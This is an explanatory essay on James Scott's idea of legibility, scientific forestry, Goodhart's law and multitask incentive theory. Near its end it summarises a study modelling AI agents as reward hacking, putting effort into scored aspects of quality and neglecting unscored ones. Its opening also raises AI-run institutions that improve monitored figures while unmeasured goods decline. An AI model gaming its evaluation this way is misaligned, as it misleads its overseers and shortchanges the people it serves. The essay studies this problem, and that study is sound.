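# Legibility, measurement and the loss of what is not measured, from James Scott's states to AI-run systems

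## What did James Scott mean by legibility?

Legibility, in the study of government, is the degree to which people, land or activity fit standard categories that a distant authority can record, compare and act on. A field with a surveyed boundary and a named owner is legible to a tax office in the capital, while a meadow that three villages share under unwritten customs is not. The term in this sense comes from James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale University who studied peasant societies in Southeast Asia. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) argued that modern states simplified the societies they governed so that officials could count and tax them, then remade those societies to fit the simplification. In doing so, he argued, states destroyed valuable things that the simplification left out. He had set out to explain why states so often treat nomads and other mobile people as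 a nuisance, and he concluded that officials wanted them settled because settled people are easier to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling.

Some writers on artificial intelligence now fear a similar problem in firms and governments run largely by AI systems. These might improve every figure they monitor while what they don't measure gets worse, perhaps without anyone noticing. Others reply that measurement has done far more good than harm, and that AI could measure much of what older states missed.

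Machine-learning researchers also use the word "legibility" to mean how easily a person can read and check the reasoning that a language model writes out. In Scott's sense, legibility is how easily those who govern a society can read it. The two senses have little to do with each other, since an AI system could explain its reasoning clearly and still have almost no information about the town it administers.

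### Before the standard categories

Scott describes the premodern state as partly blind. Its officials knew little about who their subjects were, what land they held or how much it yielded, so they taxed by rough guess. He cites a historian's finding that no community in seventeenth-century France paid more than a third of its assessment under the main land tax. The crown made up the shortfall with forced loans and the sale of offices. At worst, it billeted troops on towns, which often ruined them.

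The people whom officials could not read had good measures of their own. In the part of Malaysia that Scott knew best, someone who asked how far it was to the next village might hear "three rice-cookings", which told a walker more than a distance in miles would. Irish smallholders spoke of a "farm of one cow", because they cared whether the land would feed a family. A farmer who says that a plot yields between four and seven baskets of rice gives better information about risk than a ten-year average of 5.6 baskets, though the average looks more exact. But a treasury cannot add up rice-cookings and one-cow farms across a kingdom. Local units were also open to abuse, and lords, merchants and peasants all fought over the size of the basket.

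### The German forest

Scott's main illustration is the scientific forestry that Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. He calls it a parable and takes most of the history from the historian Henry Lowood. This account follows Scott's version, parts of which other historians doubt.

Treasury officials mainly wanted to know how much revenue a forest's timber could bring in each year. Villagers fed the forest's leaves to cattle and thatched roofs with them, cut twigs for fencing and kindling, made medicines from bark and roots, grazed animals, hunted, and made charcoal. The revenue figure covered none of these uses. Scott adds that the state typically went beyond ignoring them and tried to control or stamp out any use that interfered with its own.

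Foresters used to plan harvests by dividing a wood into as many plots as there were years in the growth cycle and felling one plot a year. They assumed that equal areas gave equal yields, but yields varied because the maps were poor and the most valuable trees grew unevenly. By the late eighteenth century officials could see a wood shortage coming, and they feared both lost revenue and mass poaching by peasants short of firewood.

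Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a precise count. His assistants walked abreast through a carefully surveyed sample plot, carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each man had started with a known number of nails, so the nails left over gave the number of trees in each class. Mathematicians then worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each class contained, treating the trunk as a cone and checking the result against real trees. This standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, became the unit of account. In modern notation, suppose that a sample plot of area *a* holds *nᵢ* trees of size class *i*, and that a standard tree of that class gives a volume *vᵢ* of wood selling at price *pᵢ*. The estimated value of a whole forest of area *A* is then

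(*A* / *a*) × Σ *nᵢ* *vᵢ* *pᵢ*

Foresters extended the calculation into tables of growth by size and age. With these tables and a few field checks, an official could closely estimate a forest's stock and future yield. The calculation left out fodder and medicinal bark, though it could have included them. Foresters counted timber because it brought in revenue for the treasury, and Scott grants that they could have applied the same methods to game or grazing land.

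Until then the foresters had only described the forest. In what Scott calls the decisive step, they grew a forest that matched the description. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. Inexperienced crews could now work from written instructions, merchants could buy uniform logs, and researchers could test a fertiliser on trees that differed in little else. Neat rows became a mark of good management in their own right. The foresters' tables also became more accurate, because the new forest had fewer features that the tables left out.

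In *Book Review*, a popular retelling, Alexander (2017) describes planners clearing the forests and replacing them with a grid of identical Norway spruce. In Scott's own account, the change is more gradual and the foresters have better reasons. They introduced spruce as a crop to restore overcut mixed woods, and the first harvest earned so much that few people wanted to go back to mixed planting. A dissenting school in Germany argued for mixed forest and natural regrowth, but it had no comparable profits to show.

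A single generation of trees, which foresters call a rotation, could take eighty years to mature. The first rotation was a success by every measure the foresters kept. The wood supply recovered, the land earned more, and trees reached harvest sooner. France, the United States and British India adopted German methods. The new forest was a disaster for the peasants from the start, because it gave them almost nothing to eat, graze or gather.

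The second rotation grew badly. Scott quotes Richard Plochmann, who wrote on West German forestry in 1968 that pure spruce commonly dropped one or two grades of timber quality over two or three generations, a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. Plochmann explained that spruce has shallow roots, but the first generation could follow the deep channels left by the old hardwoods' roots. As the soil compacted, later generations lost those channels and with them part of their nutrients. Spruce needles also rot slowly, and the acid humus they form impoverished the soil life that would have broken them down. Storms flattened even-aged stands more easily, and every tree was a potential host for pests that specialised in spruce.

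Scott took that figure from a later book that quotes Plochmann, and it concerns pure spruce stands rather than German forests as a whole. He says he confirmed the general pattern with David Smith, a forestry scholar at Yale, but he offers no yield series of his own.

German foresters also led the way in trying to repair the damage, though they kept planting a single species of conifer. They put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees, brought back lost species of spider, and introduced ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after.

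### How a record turns into a loss

Scott finds the same sequence in land registers, planned cities and collective farms. It begins with a harmless omission, since every record leaves things out. A city map that marked every pothole and bush would be nearly as big as the city and useless for finding a street. Officials do not need to describe a whole society, just as a forester does not need to list every moss. Scott says some abstraction is necessary for almost any analysis, so his point is not that the timber tables were incomplete.

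Problems start when an authority reshapes the world to fit its records. Scott attributes this power to the people who use the map, not to the map itself. Once courts accept only the titles registered in a land survey, a family whose claim rests on custom has no claim they will recognise. Scott writes that under the colonial land settlement in India, those who paid the tax became full owners, and millions of cultivators and labourers lost customary rights of access. This could happen without any hostility from the surveyors, because their records had no place for those rights.

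The loss then shows up late, or outside the record, or both. In the forest, the peasants' loss was immediate, but it fell outside the accounts, which had never included grazing or medicines. The damage to the soil did reach the accounts, because it affected the timber, but that took about a century. Three rotations can take two hundred years, which Scott puts at the working lives of perhaps six foresters. In the meantime the tables were misleading. The first spruce grew so well partly because it was using up soil that the old mixed forest had built, so the tables counted some of the damage as income.

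This also bears on which losses get repaired. Scott's foresters responded to a decline that affected the timber they sold. Scott mentions no comparable effort to restore what the villagers had lost.

### Surnames and ordinary government

Scott's history of surnames, which is almost as long as his account of the forest, suggests that his argument is not against official records in general. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent family name. The great majority of men shared a few Christian names, so a tax collector with a list full of Johns and Williams could not tell who had paid. Clerks wrote down a second name, sometimes inventing one, and over generations people came to use the name on the roll.

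Colonial governments did the same thing faster. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered the population to take surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Local officials received a few pages each, and whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter. The governor expected the register to cost as much as 20,000 pesos and to bring in at least 100,000 a year. Most of the new registers omitted people's earlier names, so officials could no longer trace who had owned or paid what before the reform.

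The motive was revenue, but the people recorded also benefited. An English peasant's eldest son could use his father's recorded name to claim his father's land, and a taxpayer with a clear identity could avoid paying twice. Voter rolls, court records and the control of epidemics all depend on identifying people. In a modern example, Scott writes that a network of sample hospitals allowed the United States' disease-control centre in Atlanta to "discover", in the epidemiologist's sense of the word, toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. Such central records let officials intervene early in an epidemic, and he grants that some of these interventions save lives.

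### Mētis

Scott is also concerned with practical, local knowledge that people gain by doing and can hardly write down as rules. He calls it *mētis*, a Greek word. His plainest example is the harbour pilot. The captain of a large freighter knows navigation in general, but near port hands the ship over to a pilot who knows the local currents, sandbars and traffic. Much of that knowledge would be useless in the next harbour. Another example comes from a legend in which Native Americans told early New England settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a fixed date in an almanac, this rule adjusts for a late spring or a cold hillside.

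Scott argues that formal plans always depend on such knowledge, though planners don't acknowledge it. His best evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every written regulation exactly and production slows drastically. If the regulations described the work completely, obeying them would not slow production. He also cites a study of two East German factories that met their quotas only through two jobs that were not on the organisation chart. One employee kept worn-out machines running, and another drove around the country bartering soap powder and champagne for spare parts.

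These cases are strong evidence that written procedures are incomplete. They do not establish that practical knowledge is better than science, and Scott says he does not want to romanticise it. He accepts that it often goes together with monopoly and domination. He objects to planners who dismiss practical knowledge altogether, because it can disappear. Soviet collective farms, he writes, treated farmers as factory hands and destroyed many of the peasants' skills.

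### The four conditions for disaster

If records serve voters and doctors as well as tax collectors, record-keeping alone can't explain the worst episodes in Scott's book, such as Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. Scott says a full-scale disaster needs four conditions together.

1. **Administrative ordering of nature and society.** This covers the surveys, registers and standard units already described. It gives a state the capacity to intervene on a large scale.
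2. **High-modernist ideology.** High modernism is Scott's name for a strong confidence that experts can redesign society from above by scientific and technical planning. It provides the desire.
3. **A state willing and able to coerce.** It provides the determination to carry the plan through against objections.
4. **A civil society too weak to resist.** War, revolution or economic collapse has often left people in this position, and so has colonial rule.

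Measurement supplies only the first condition. In a later chapter Scott makes the same argument with three conditions, combining the urge to order society and high modernism into one.

Scott calls high modernism a faith whose believers claimed the prestige of science without keeping its habit of doubt. They came from both the left and the right, and his list includes Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier, the Shah of Iran and the New York planner Robert Moses. He thinks their ambition could lead to useful reform where they had to bargain with organised citizens and parliaments. The blog essay *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) describes him as anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific or anti-modern, and his text supports that reading.

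His most sobering example of the first condition is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office produced in May 1941, under Nazi occupation. Each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. Dutch officials had the data because they kept unusually thorough population registers. The map guided the round-ups, and the occupiers eventually deported some 65,000 people. The registers gave them the means to do this, but Scott observes that the same information could in principle have been used to feed the city's Jews.

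Scott's four conditions do not fully fit his forest example. He dates high modernism, one of the four, to the industrial age, from roughly 1830, decades after the first timber tables. The Saxon foresters had a narrow aim rather than a plan to remake humanity, but they also had a good method and a state behind them, and by Scott's account that was enough to ruin the peasants' forest and wear out the soil. The four conditions are therefore best read as an account of catastrophe, since the slow loss of things that nobody recorded appears to need less. It may not need a state either. Scott holds that large-scale capitalism standardises people and places as vigorously as governments do, though for a company the simplification has to be profitable.

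### Proxies, indicators and targets

Scott wrote about maps and registers. Economists and computer scientists describe a closely related problem in a vocabulary of their own, and a call centre is enough to introduce it. Suppose that the manager wants callers' problems solved. She cannot check that for thousands of calls, so she records how long each one lasts, on the theory that competent staff finish quickly. Call length is a **proxy**, a measurable quantity that she uses in place of the thing she actually wants. When average call length goes on the weekly report from which she judges how the centre is doing, it is an **indicator**. If she then pays a bonus for short calls, it becomes a **target**, an indicator that someone earns a reward for improving. (A computer system that engineers train to improve a figure has a target in the same sense.)

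Staff soon learn to get rid of difficult callers. Average call length falls and the report looks excellent, but more people hang up with their problem unsolved. A short call was decent evidence of a competent employee before the bonus, but now it is also evidence that the employee cut the caller off. This is an example of **Goodhart's law**, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. If nothing on the manager's report tracks whether problems get solved, then solved problems are an **unmeasured good** in this centre, meaning something people value that no indicator in use tracks. An unmeasured good may still be possible to track, and here the manager could ring back a sample of callers.

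People can spoil a target by misreporting or by changing what they do. Scott mentions that American commanders in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead, which their superiors used to judge progress. His example of changed behaviour is a French tax on doors and windows, introduced in the 1790s and abolished in 1917. An assessor could count the openings from the street and roughly judge the size of the house. Peasants responded by building and renovating with as few openings as possible. In the German forest the authority had remade the world to fit its record, but here the householders did it themselves to keep their tax down. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate per window, but the families went on living in dark, badly aired rooms, and Scott says the damage to their health lasted for more than a century.

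## Does the historical record support Scott?

Historians can check two claims in Scott's forest story: that an authority imposed a uniform plan on the woods, and that timber yields later fell because of it.

The first claim is too simple. Germany became a nation state only in 1871, and Hölzl and Oosthoek point out in *State Forestry in Northern Europe* that no central administration ever ran its forests except under the Nazis and in Communist East Germany. Each kingdom and duchy had its own foresters, and beech and oak woods survived alongside the new spruce. The straight rows are better understood as a model that foresters taught and exported than as a description of every German wood. Hölzl and Oosthoek are close to Scott on motive, though, describing European state forestry as an Enlightenment project to control land and people as well as to harness resources.

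They also give a reason to be wary of the older sources. Foresters wrote the first histories of forestry in the nineteenth century, which gave their profession a tradition to point to. They commonly argued that overcutting had made scientific forestry necessary, and that only strong institutions run by experts could keep the woods productive. Scott departs from these histories by putting the crown's revenue at the centre of his account.

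Modern forestry also had a success that Scott barely mentions in his parable. Across northern Europe, forest area shrank for centuries and then began to grow again after modern forestry arrived. The recovery began early in the German states and Denmark, and late in Britain and the Netherlands, where state forestry also came late. Hölzl and Oosthoek note that the recovery generally coincided with industrialisation and the growth of towns, so foresters can't take all the credit. Forest area is also a poor test of Scott's argument, because a hectare of spruce plantation counts the same as a hectare of old mixed woodland.

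The second claim, about yields, still rests mainly on Plochmann's figure for pure spruce stands. Scott later made the claim sound stronger. In an essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, he wrote of a "steep decline in growth and production" and linked it to the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death. But Germans mostly used that word from around 1980, for damage that they blamed on acid rain and other air pollution, which, unlike soil exhaustion, does not result from planting a single species. Plochmann wrote in 1968, before the alarm about pollution, so his figure is not obviously a product of it, and his explanation in terms of roots and soil is plausible. His evidence supports a real decline in some spruce forests, but not a general collapse of German forestry. Scott admitted in a note to the essay that in shortening the story "I simplify as well."

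### The schemes that worked

Scott's subtitle refers to "certain schemes" that failed, and critics have asked about the schemes that did not. Paul Seabright's review of the book, *The Aestheticising Vice* (1999), opens with the story of a vineyard in the Languedoc. In the early 1970s a wealthy couple with no experience of wine-making were told by two professors that the site had a theoretically ideal microclimate. They planted the vines that theory recommended and followed the textbook. The wine was excellent, and one guide compared it to Château Lafite. Seabright says that everyone he tells the story to expects it to end badly. He argues that people enjoy hearing about experts who fail, but forget this when their children fall ill or they board an aeroplane. He thinks Scott shares this bias without noticing it.

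Choosing a vineyard because it succeeded gives no better a sample than choosing a forest because it failed. But the statistical part of the objection is hard to escape. If ten disasters all began with a government survey, but governments carried out a thousand surveys in the same period, only one survey in a hundred led to disaster. Scott's cases show that disasters tend to share certain features, but they can't show how often those features lead to disaster.

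Scott's four conditions partly answer this objection, since he never claimed that surveys alone were enough to cause great harm. To test his claim properly, however, he would need to look for places that met all four conditions and avoided such harm, which his book does not do systematically. A single well-documented case can still establish that the mechanism exists, but because of the selection problem, the book is not a reliable guide to how common such losses are.

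### Measurement or force?

All of Scott's worst cases involve both record-keeping and compulsion, and his readers disagree about which did the damage. Timothy Lee, a technology-policy scholar who took part in the Cato debate, blames compulsion. He points out that the internet standardised addresses worldwide, on a larger scale than any land survey, and that most users joined voluntarily. Nobody has to use their real name there, and people can keep several identities or none.

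Tanzania, which Scott covers in a chapter, allows a rough test of his argument because the government promoted its plan for years before it used force. From 1967 President Julius Nyerere urged farmers to leave their scattered homesteads for villages with schools, clinics and clean water, but he insisted that nobody should have to go. Most stayed. In 1973 the government made village life compulsory, and over the next three years officials moved at least five million people, sometimes burning the old houses so that families could not return. They placed many villages along roads, which suited administrators but left farmers far from the fields they knew. Food production fell and the country imported grain, although a drought in the same years makes it hard to say how much of the shortfall the resettlement caused.

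The plan had existed for six years without doing comparable harm, which supports Timothy Lee's view. But force explains only why so many people moved. They ended up on the wrong land because the planners had a crude picture of farming. A government that knew which soils each family worked could have been just as brutal and still done less damage to the harvest.

Too much legibility also seems an unlikely cause of Tanzania's troubles, since the state did the most harm while its records were still poor. Officials knew very little about the people they moved, and wanted them in villages partly because they would be easier to reach and count there.

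In his reply to the Cato essays, Scott agreed that coercion matters and added that it comes in degrees. He put the Dutch in Java at the coercive end. They decided that a loosely connected group of people were "Chinese", though those people did not describe themselves that way, and gave them a separate zone, courts, schools, police and headmen. After about sixty years, people had embraced the label as their identity. Common law came somewhere in the middle, because local custom could still influence it, though mostly through elites. Language was at the other end. It is highly standardised, even though academies and grammarians have never managed to control how people speak.

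### What the counted gain

Scott's Cato essay contains one of the best arguments for official records. A road in Connecticut joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work well for residents, but someone injured in a car crash needs to give the ambulance dispatcher an unambiguous name, such as the official "Route 77".

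Legal protection depends on records in a similar way. In the same debate Brad DeLong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, described how the Byzantine emperor Justinian complained in 542 that private individuals were hiring away soldiers whom the state had trained and paid. Great landowners used such men to frighten their tenants. One of these landowners, Flavius Apion, had headed Justinian's bureaucracy. A letter survives from a tenant called Anoup, whose cattle had died and who owed Apion money. Anoup was legally free, but he called himself Apion's "wretched slave" and begged for mercy. The countryside was illegible to the emperor, and this does not seem to have made Anoup freer. Scott suggests that local arrangements protect people from the state, and DeLong replies that they do so "perhaps" and "sometimes".

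Anoup's position was probably a common one. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, argues that rulers who know little about a region often leave local elites to govern it and give up revenue and control in return. Peasants about whom the state knows little may therefore still be under the control of a local elite. As information improves, rulers can monitor these elites, and replacing them with state agents becomes more attractive. Rulers then have a reason to pay for censuses and tax offices, which bring little immediate benefit while the elites are in charge.

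In Soviet Central Asia in the 1920s, poor records left women without rights that the law had given them. Lee and Zhang (2013) describe the case in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, drawing on Gregory Massell's work. The Soviet authorities banned child marriage, marriage by abduction and bride-price, and gave women the right to start a divorce. Couples had to register a marriage with evidence of their ages and mutual consent. Outside the main towns, officials could not enforce these rules. Men went to a mullah for a private ceremony and did not report births, and a girl without a birth record would have struggled to prove that she was too young to marry. A few years later the same government forced collective farms on the region, and in Kazakhstan the famine that followed killed more than a million people. Greater reach would have helped the state protect those girls, but it also made collectivisation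 possible.

Wealthy democracies still leave people out of their official data. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality reports that many important federal data collections omit the millions of people living in United States territories. The Census Bureau also undercounts Deaf people and collects no data on their use of American Sign Language. The centre argues that policymakers can't understand needs they have no figures for. It is difficult to measure how much worse off the missing people are, because the data needed to do so are missing too.

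### Counting how well states count

Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang, both then at Stanford University, tried to measure legibility itself by looking at the ages people give census-takers. People who have little to do with a state often don't know exactly how old they are, so they round to a number like 30 or 45. Contact with the state changes this because rules about voting, school and pensions give people a reason to know their age, birth certificates help them keep track of it, and schools teach them the arithmetic.

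Demographers have a simple test for rounding, called the Whipple index. If *N* people give their ages and *N*₀,₅ of them give one that ends in 0 or 5, the index is

*W* = 100 × *N*₀,₅ / (0.2 × *N*)

With no rounding, about a fifth of ages end in 0 or 5 and the index is 100. If everybody rounds, it is 500. Lee and Zhang preferred the Myers index, which covers all ten final digits. It averages over ten overlapping age ranges, so that the natural thinning of older age groups does not distort the result. If *s*_d is the percentage of people whose age ends in digit *d*, then

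*M* = ½ × Σ |*s*_d − 10|

The Myers index (*M*) runs from 0 to 90, and Lee and Zhang define legibility as 90 − *M*. Canada scored 0.18 in 1991 and Pakistan 45.67 in 1973. Nearly 46 percent of people in Pakistan would have had to give a different final digit for their age to make the digits evenly distributed.

Lee and Zhang published their main article on the subject in 2017. According to Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, an unsigned set of study notes on the article, they used 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012. In 399 observations of provinces in twelve countries, more legible provinces collected more income tax, after allowing for income, population density, rough terrain and distance from the capital. A comparison of up to 111 countries found lower infant mortality, higher literacy and higher school enrolment where censuses recorded ages more accurately. For Kenya in the 2000s, an increase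 of one standard deviation in legibility went with about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

These associations are large, but Lee and Zhang call them suggestive rather than causal. A competent government may both count people well and run good clinics without the one causing the other. The link with literacy is also partly circular, because schooling helps teach people to work out their age. The notes' own figures don't always agree either, so the direction of the results deserves more trust than their size. In the notes, the same increase in legibility would add $320 million to the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh's tax revenue of $2.3 billion, a rise of 14 percent, but would also more than double tax as a share of the economy.

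A more important limit for Scott's argument is that tax receipts, infant deaths and school enrolment are all things that states record. If better records had caused a loss in Kenya that nobody tracks, this design could not have found it. Still, a drop in infant deaths is an enormous good, and anyone who thinks a hidden loss outweighs it should be able to say what was lost.

Accurate age records do not guarantee that a government is well informed, either. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China*, a 2024 conference paper, distinguishes a state's ability to collect information from the distortion of that information as officials report it upwards. A census might record ages accurately while local officials falsify other information.

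Other research supports the link with taxation and qualifies it. vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, in *No taxation without informational foundation*, combined cross-national statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile, and concluded that accurate information helps a state build its power to tax. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) examines the land survey that Napoleon ordered in France and argues that, when politics is unstable, such a survey may have only local effects. In a randomised experiment in Liberia, adding the owner's name and a photograph of the property to property-tax notices raised payment from 2 percent to just over 8 percent, but only when the notice also explained the penalties. VoxDev's *Tax capacity*, a digest of development research, draws the lesson that legibility and enforcement work together.

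The same digest reports a result that seems to fit Scott's argument. In Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, local chiefs collected more tax than state agents because they knew more about who could pay. Li, Liu and Ma (2026) found something similar in imperial China. In 267 prefectures between 960 and 1911, gazetteers, which were regional encyclopedias, helped the state extend its power into the localities through detailed, concrete records of what was distinctive about each place.

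This complicates Scott's contrast between official simplification and local knowledge. A state can learn about a place from a description that keeps its peculiarities, although such descriptions are much harder to combine into totals. In both China and Kananga, local detail made the state more effective, so it does not necessarily shield people from the state.

### Do prices preserve local knowledge?

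Many admirers of free markets read Scott as an ally of Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist. Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let these people coordinate without sharing that knowledge. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise without needing to know why.

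The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks Scott's argument also counts against Hayek. In a passage quoted by Cato Unbound, he argued that long-distance trade depends on standard categories, which destroy local knowledge instead of passing it on. Someone who buys a standard grade of wheat from a distant exchange learns its price but almost nothing about the farm. Farrell concluded that the case for markets is weaker than Hayek's followers suppose, because other forms of economic order can also carry informal knowledge and may sometimes do it better.

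Timothy Lee replied that everyone who passes information to a stranger leaves some of it out, so this problem can't be unique to prices. Lee's concern is whether standards compete. If supermarkets sell tasteless tomatoes because the usual grades ignore flavour, another firm can set up a stricter grade and win customers. Competitors have less room to correct a state standard this way. Another commentator in the exchange was also hopeful about trade in standard goods, because a port that oil shipments pay for can handle unusual toys as well.

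Scott conceded that standardisation can bring massive gains in wealth and freedom, and he called Hayek's case strong for small owners in competitive markets. But he argued that large firms constantly try to escape competition through lobbying, collusion and legal manoeuvres, which leaves their customers and suppliers with little real choice. He suggested that libertarians might aim for institutions "more like languages and less like markets."

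Jacob Levy, a political theorist at McGill University, pressed Scott on the difference between market incentives and state force. A high land price may tempt a farmer to sell and abandon what he knows about the place, but it does not force him off the land as the Union Army forced out American Indians. Levy also warned libertarians that their ideal state, which enforces property and contracts, needs excellent maps and must know who its members are.

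The German forest example suggests that Farrell is right about goods without a price. The foresters used timber prices, which gave them no reason to count fodder or medicinal bark. Timothy Lee's remedy works when buyers notice something is missing and can pay for a better version. Villagers who had gathered leaves for free were not customers, so no one had a reason to win them back.

### What Scott would do instead

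In *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written the week after Scott's death, Henry Farrell (2024) praises the force of Scott's criticism but says its biggest weakness is the lack of a compelling general alternative. Scott accepted, "somewhat grudgingly" in Farrell's words, that modern societies rely on huge bureaucracies and markets for the things that make life tolerable. He valued democracy as a check on officials and as another source of information, but never worked out how democracy, bureaucracies and markets should fit together. Farrell doubts that many people, peasants included, want to return to a society built on peasant knowledge. He mentions the economist Suresh Naidu's suggestion that people build high modernism "better and different".

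The criticism is fair, though Scott does offer some advice at the end of his book. He recommends taking small steps, preferring reversible changes, planning for surprises, and assuming that the people involved will improve on the plan. *High modernism and expert knowledge* finds a similarly moderate conclusion in the book, that planners should let the people affected help with the design. This is good advice for someone laying out a housing estate, but much less useful to a health ministry that has to decide this month whom to vaccinate first, or to a tax office that must treat a million households alike.

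Scott made his clearest concessions at the end of the Cato exchange. He repeated that local practices often include oppression, and he called legibility a capacity that is good or bad depending on its purpose.

### When simplification destroys what it leaves out

Purpose can't be the whole answer, because the foresters didn't mean to harm the forest and Nyerere wanted clinics and clean water. What an authority does with its record matters more. Connecticut took nothing away when it gave its road a number, and the people of Durham went on calling it the Guilford Road. Simplification becomes destructive when an authority removes something that an unrecorded good depended on, as the foresters did when they cleared the trees that had given villagers their fodder.

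How far the damage goes then depends on whether the people who suffer it can refuse, complain or take their business elsewhere. If they can, someone is likely to find out while there is still time to change course. Tanzanian farmers could ignore their government's plan only until 1973. Records can even make refusal easier, as when a woman uses her registered age to escape a forced marriage.

The right to say no is good protection against what happened in Tanzania, but it offers very little against a loss that takes a century to appear, because people can only refuse a harm they can see coming. The first crop of spruce grew splendidly while the soil beneath it got worse, and if everyone involved had voted freely, they might well have chosen to plant more.

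## Why does pursuing a measured target drain what the measure leaves out?

Pursuing a measured target harms what the measure leaves out only when the pursuit uses up something both need, such as a worker's time, a firm's money or the soil under a forest. Economists modeled this for employees around 1990, and computer scientists later built similar models for AI systems. The models also show when the harm does not occur.

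### Two tasks and one measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage, even where good measures of output exist. Under the standard theory of incentives, employers should tie pay to results. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the theory had gone wrong by assuming that a worker has only one task.

They illustrate the problem with a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test scores. Supporters of such schemes expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests did not cover. (Some teachers might do worse than neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one in South Carolina who gave her geography classes answers to a state test in order to raise her own rating.)

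In the simplest version of the model, the teacher puts effort *t* into tested skills and effort *u* into untested ones. The school sees a test score, which is *t* plus some random error, and pays a salary plus a bonus of *α* for each point. It cannot observe *u* at all. If *C*(*t*, *u*) is the personal cost of all this effort, the teacher does best by choosing *t* and *u* to maximise

*αt* − *C*(*t*, *u*)

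The teacher earns nothing for teaching untested skills, so she teaches them only as much as she wants to anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume she wants to teach them to some extent, because people get some satisfaction from their work.

What the bonus does to *u* depends on how the two kinds of effort interact. Suppose that an hour of test drill leaves the teacher with less energy for discussing a poem. A cost function made up for illustration is

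*C*(*t*, *u*) = ½*t*² + ½*u*² + ½*tu* − 6*t* − 6*u*

The terms with a 6 represent her satisfaction in teaching, and the term ½*tu* represents the competition between the two tasks. Her best choice is *t* = 4 + 4*α*/3 and *u* = 4 − 2*α*/3. With no bonus, she puts 4 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 3 moves her to 8 units on tested skills and 2 on untested ones, and a bonus of 6 moves her to 12 and 0. She likes poetry as much as before, but each hour she spends on it now reduces her bonus.

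A sensible school takes this into account when it sets the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best one is

*α* = (*B*ₜ − *B*ᵤ*C*ₜᵤ/*C*ᵤᵤ) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*ₜₜ − *C*ₜᵤ²/*C*ᵤᵤ))

Here *B*ₜ and *B*ᵤ are what the school gains from one more unit of each kind of effort, and the terms in *C* are second derivatives of the cost. The denominator lowers the bonus when the test is noisy (*σ*²) and the teacher dislikes risk (*r*). The numerator matters more here, because it subtracts the value of the untested teaching that the bonus displaces. In the example it is *B*ₜ − ½*B*ᵤ. If effort on untested skills is worth twice as much to the school as effort on tested ones, the best bonus is zero, even with a perfectly accurate test. If it is worth more than twice as much, the formula gives a negative bonus, so the school should pay teachers less for higher scores.

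### Why a flat wage can be best

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to home building. Contractors who remodel houses often finish late, which can be miserable for the family living there, but few of their contracts reward or penalize timing, though contracts for commercial buildings commonly do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality standards, whereas a family can time the job but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

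Suppose the contractor finds every hour of work equally tiring, whatever she spends it on, and will work a certain number of hours without any special incentive. Suppose also that a job done with no care at all is worthless. If the family pays extra for speed, an hour spent on speed earns her more than an hour spent on care and is no more tiring. She moves all her hours to speed, and the job becomes worthless. Under a flat wage she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she may as well divide it as the family asks. The flat wage is better for the family even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, in which case the usual economic reason for avoiding bonuses doesn't apply.

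This result assumes that the contractor will do decent work for a flat wage, since someone who worked only for bonuses would do nothing without them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support in existing studies of American business. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople than to use independent agents on commission when managers found individual sales hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus. A franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has a reason to look after it, but a manager on a large sales bonus might run it down. Other explanations could also fit these patterns.

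In the model, an employer can also keep strong incentives where they work by giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with a bonus, and the rest to another, on a salary. A school might have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-level thinking. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A contractor, for example, can hardly leave courtesy to someone else.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. An agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, and its developers score only some of them. The weight the agent gives an aspect depends on the aspect's true importance, *w*, its weight in the score, *r*, and a number *λ*, between 0 and 1, that describes how far the score, rather than the developers' real aim, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent behaves as if a scored aspect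 had the weight *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* and an unscored aspect only (1 − *λ*)*w*. Unscored aspects therefore always get the smallest weight relative to their importance, and under fairly general conditions they get too little effort.

"Too little" here means less than in an ideal division of effort. An AI assistant could be less tactful than the ideal and still more tactful than the assistant it replaced, so Wang and Huang's theorem does not prove that anything declines. Proving a decline requires a model that compares the outcome with the starting point.

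### Many goods and an incomplete proxy

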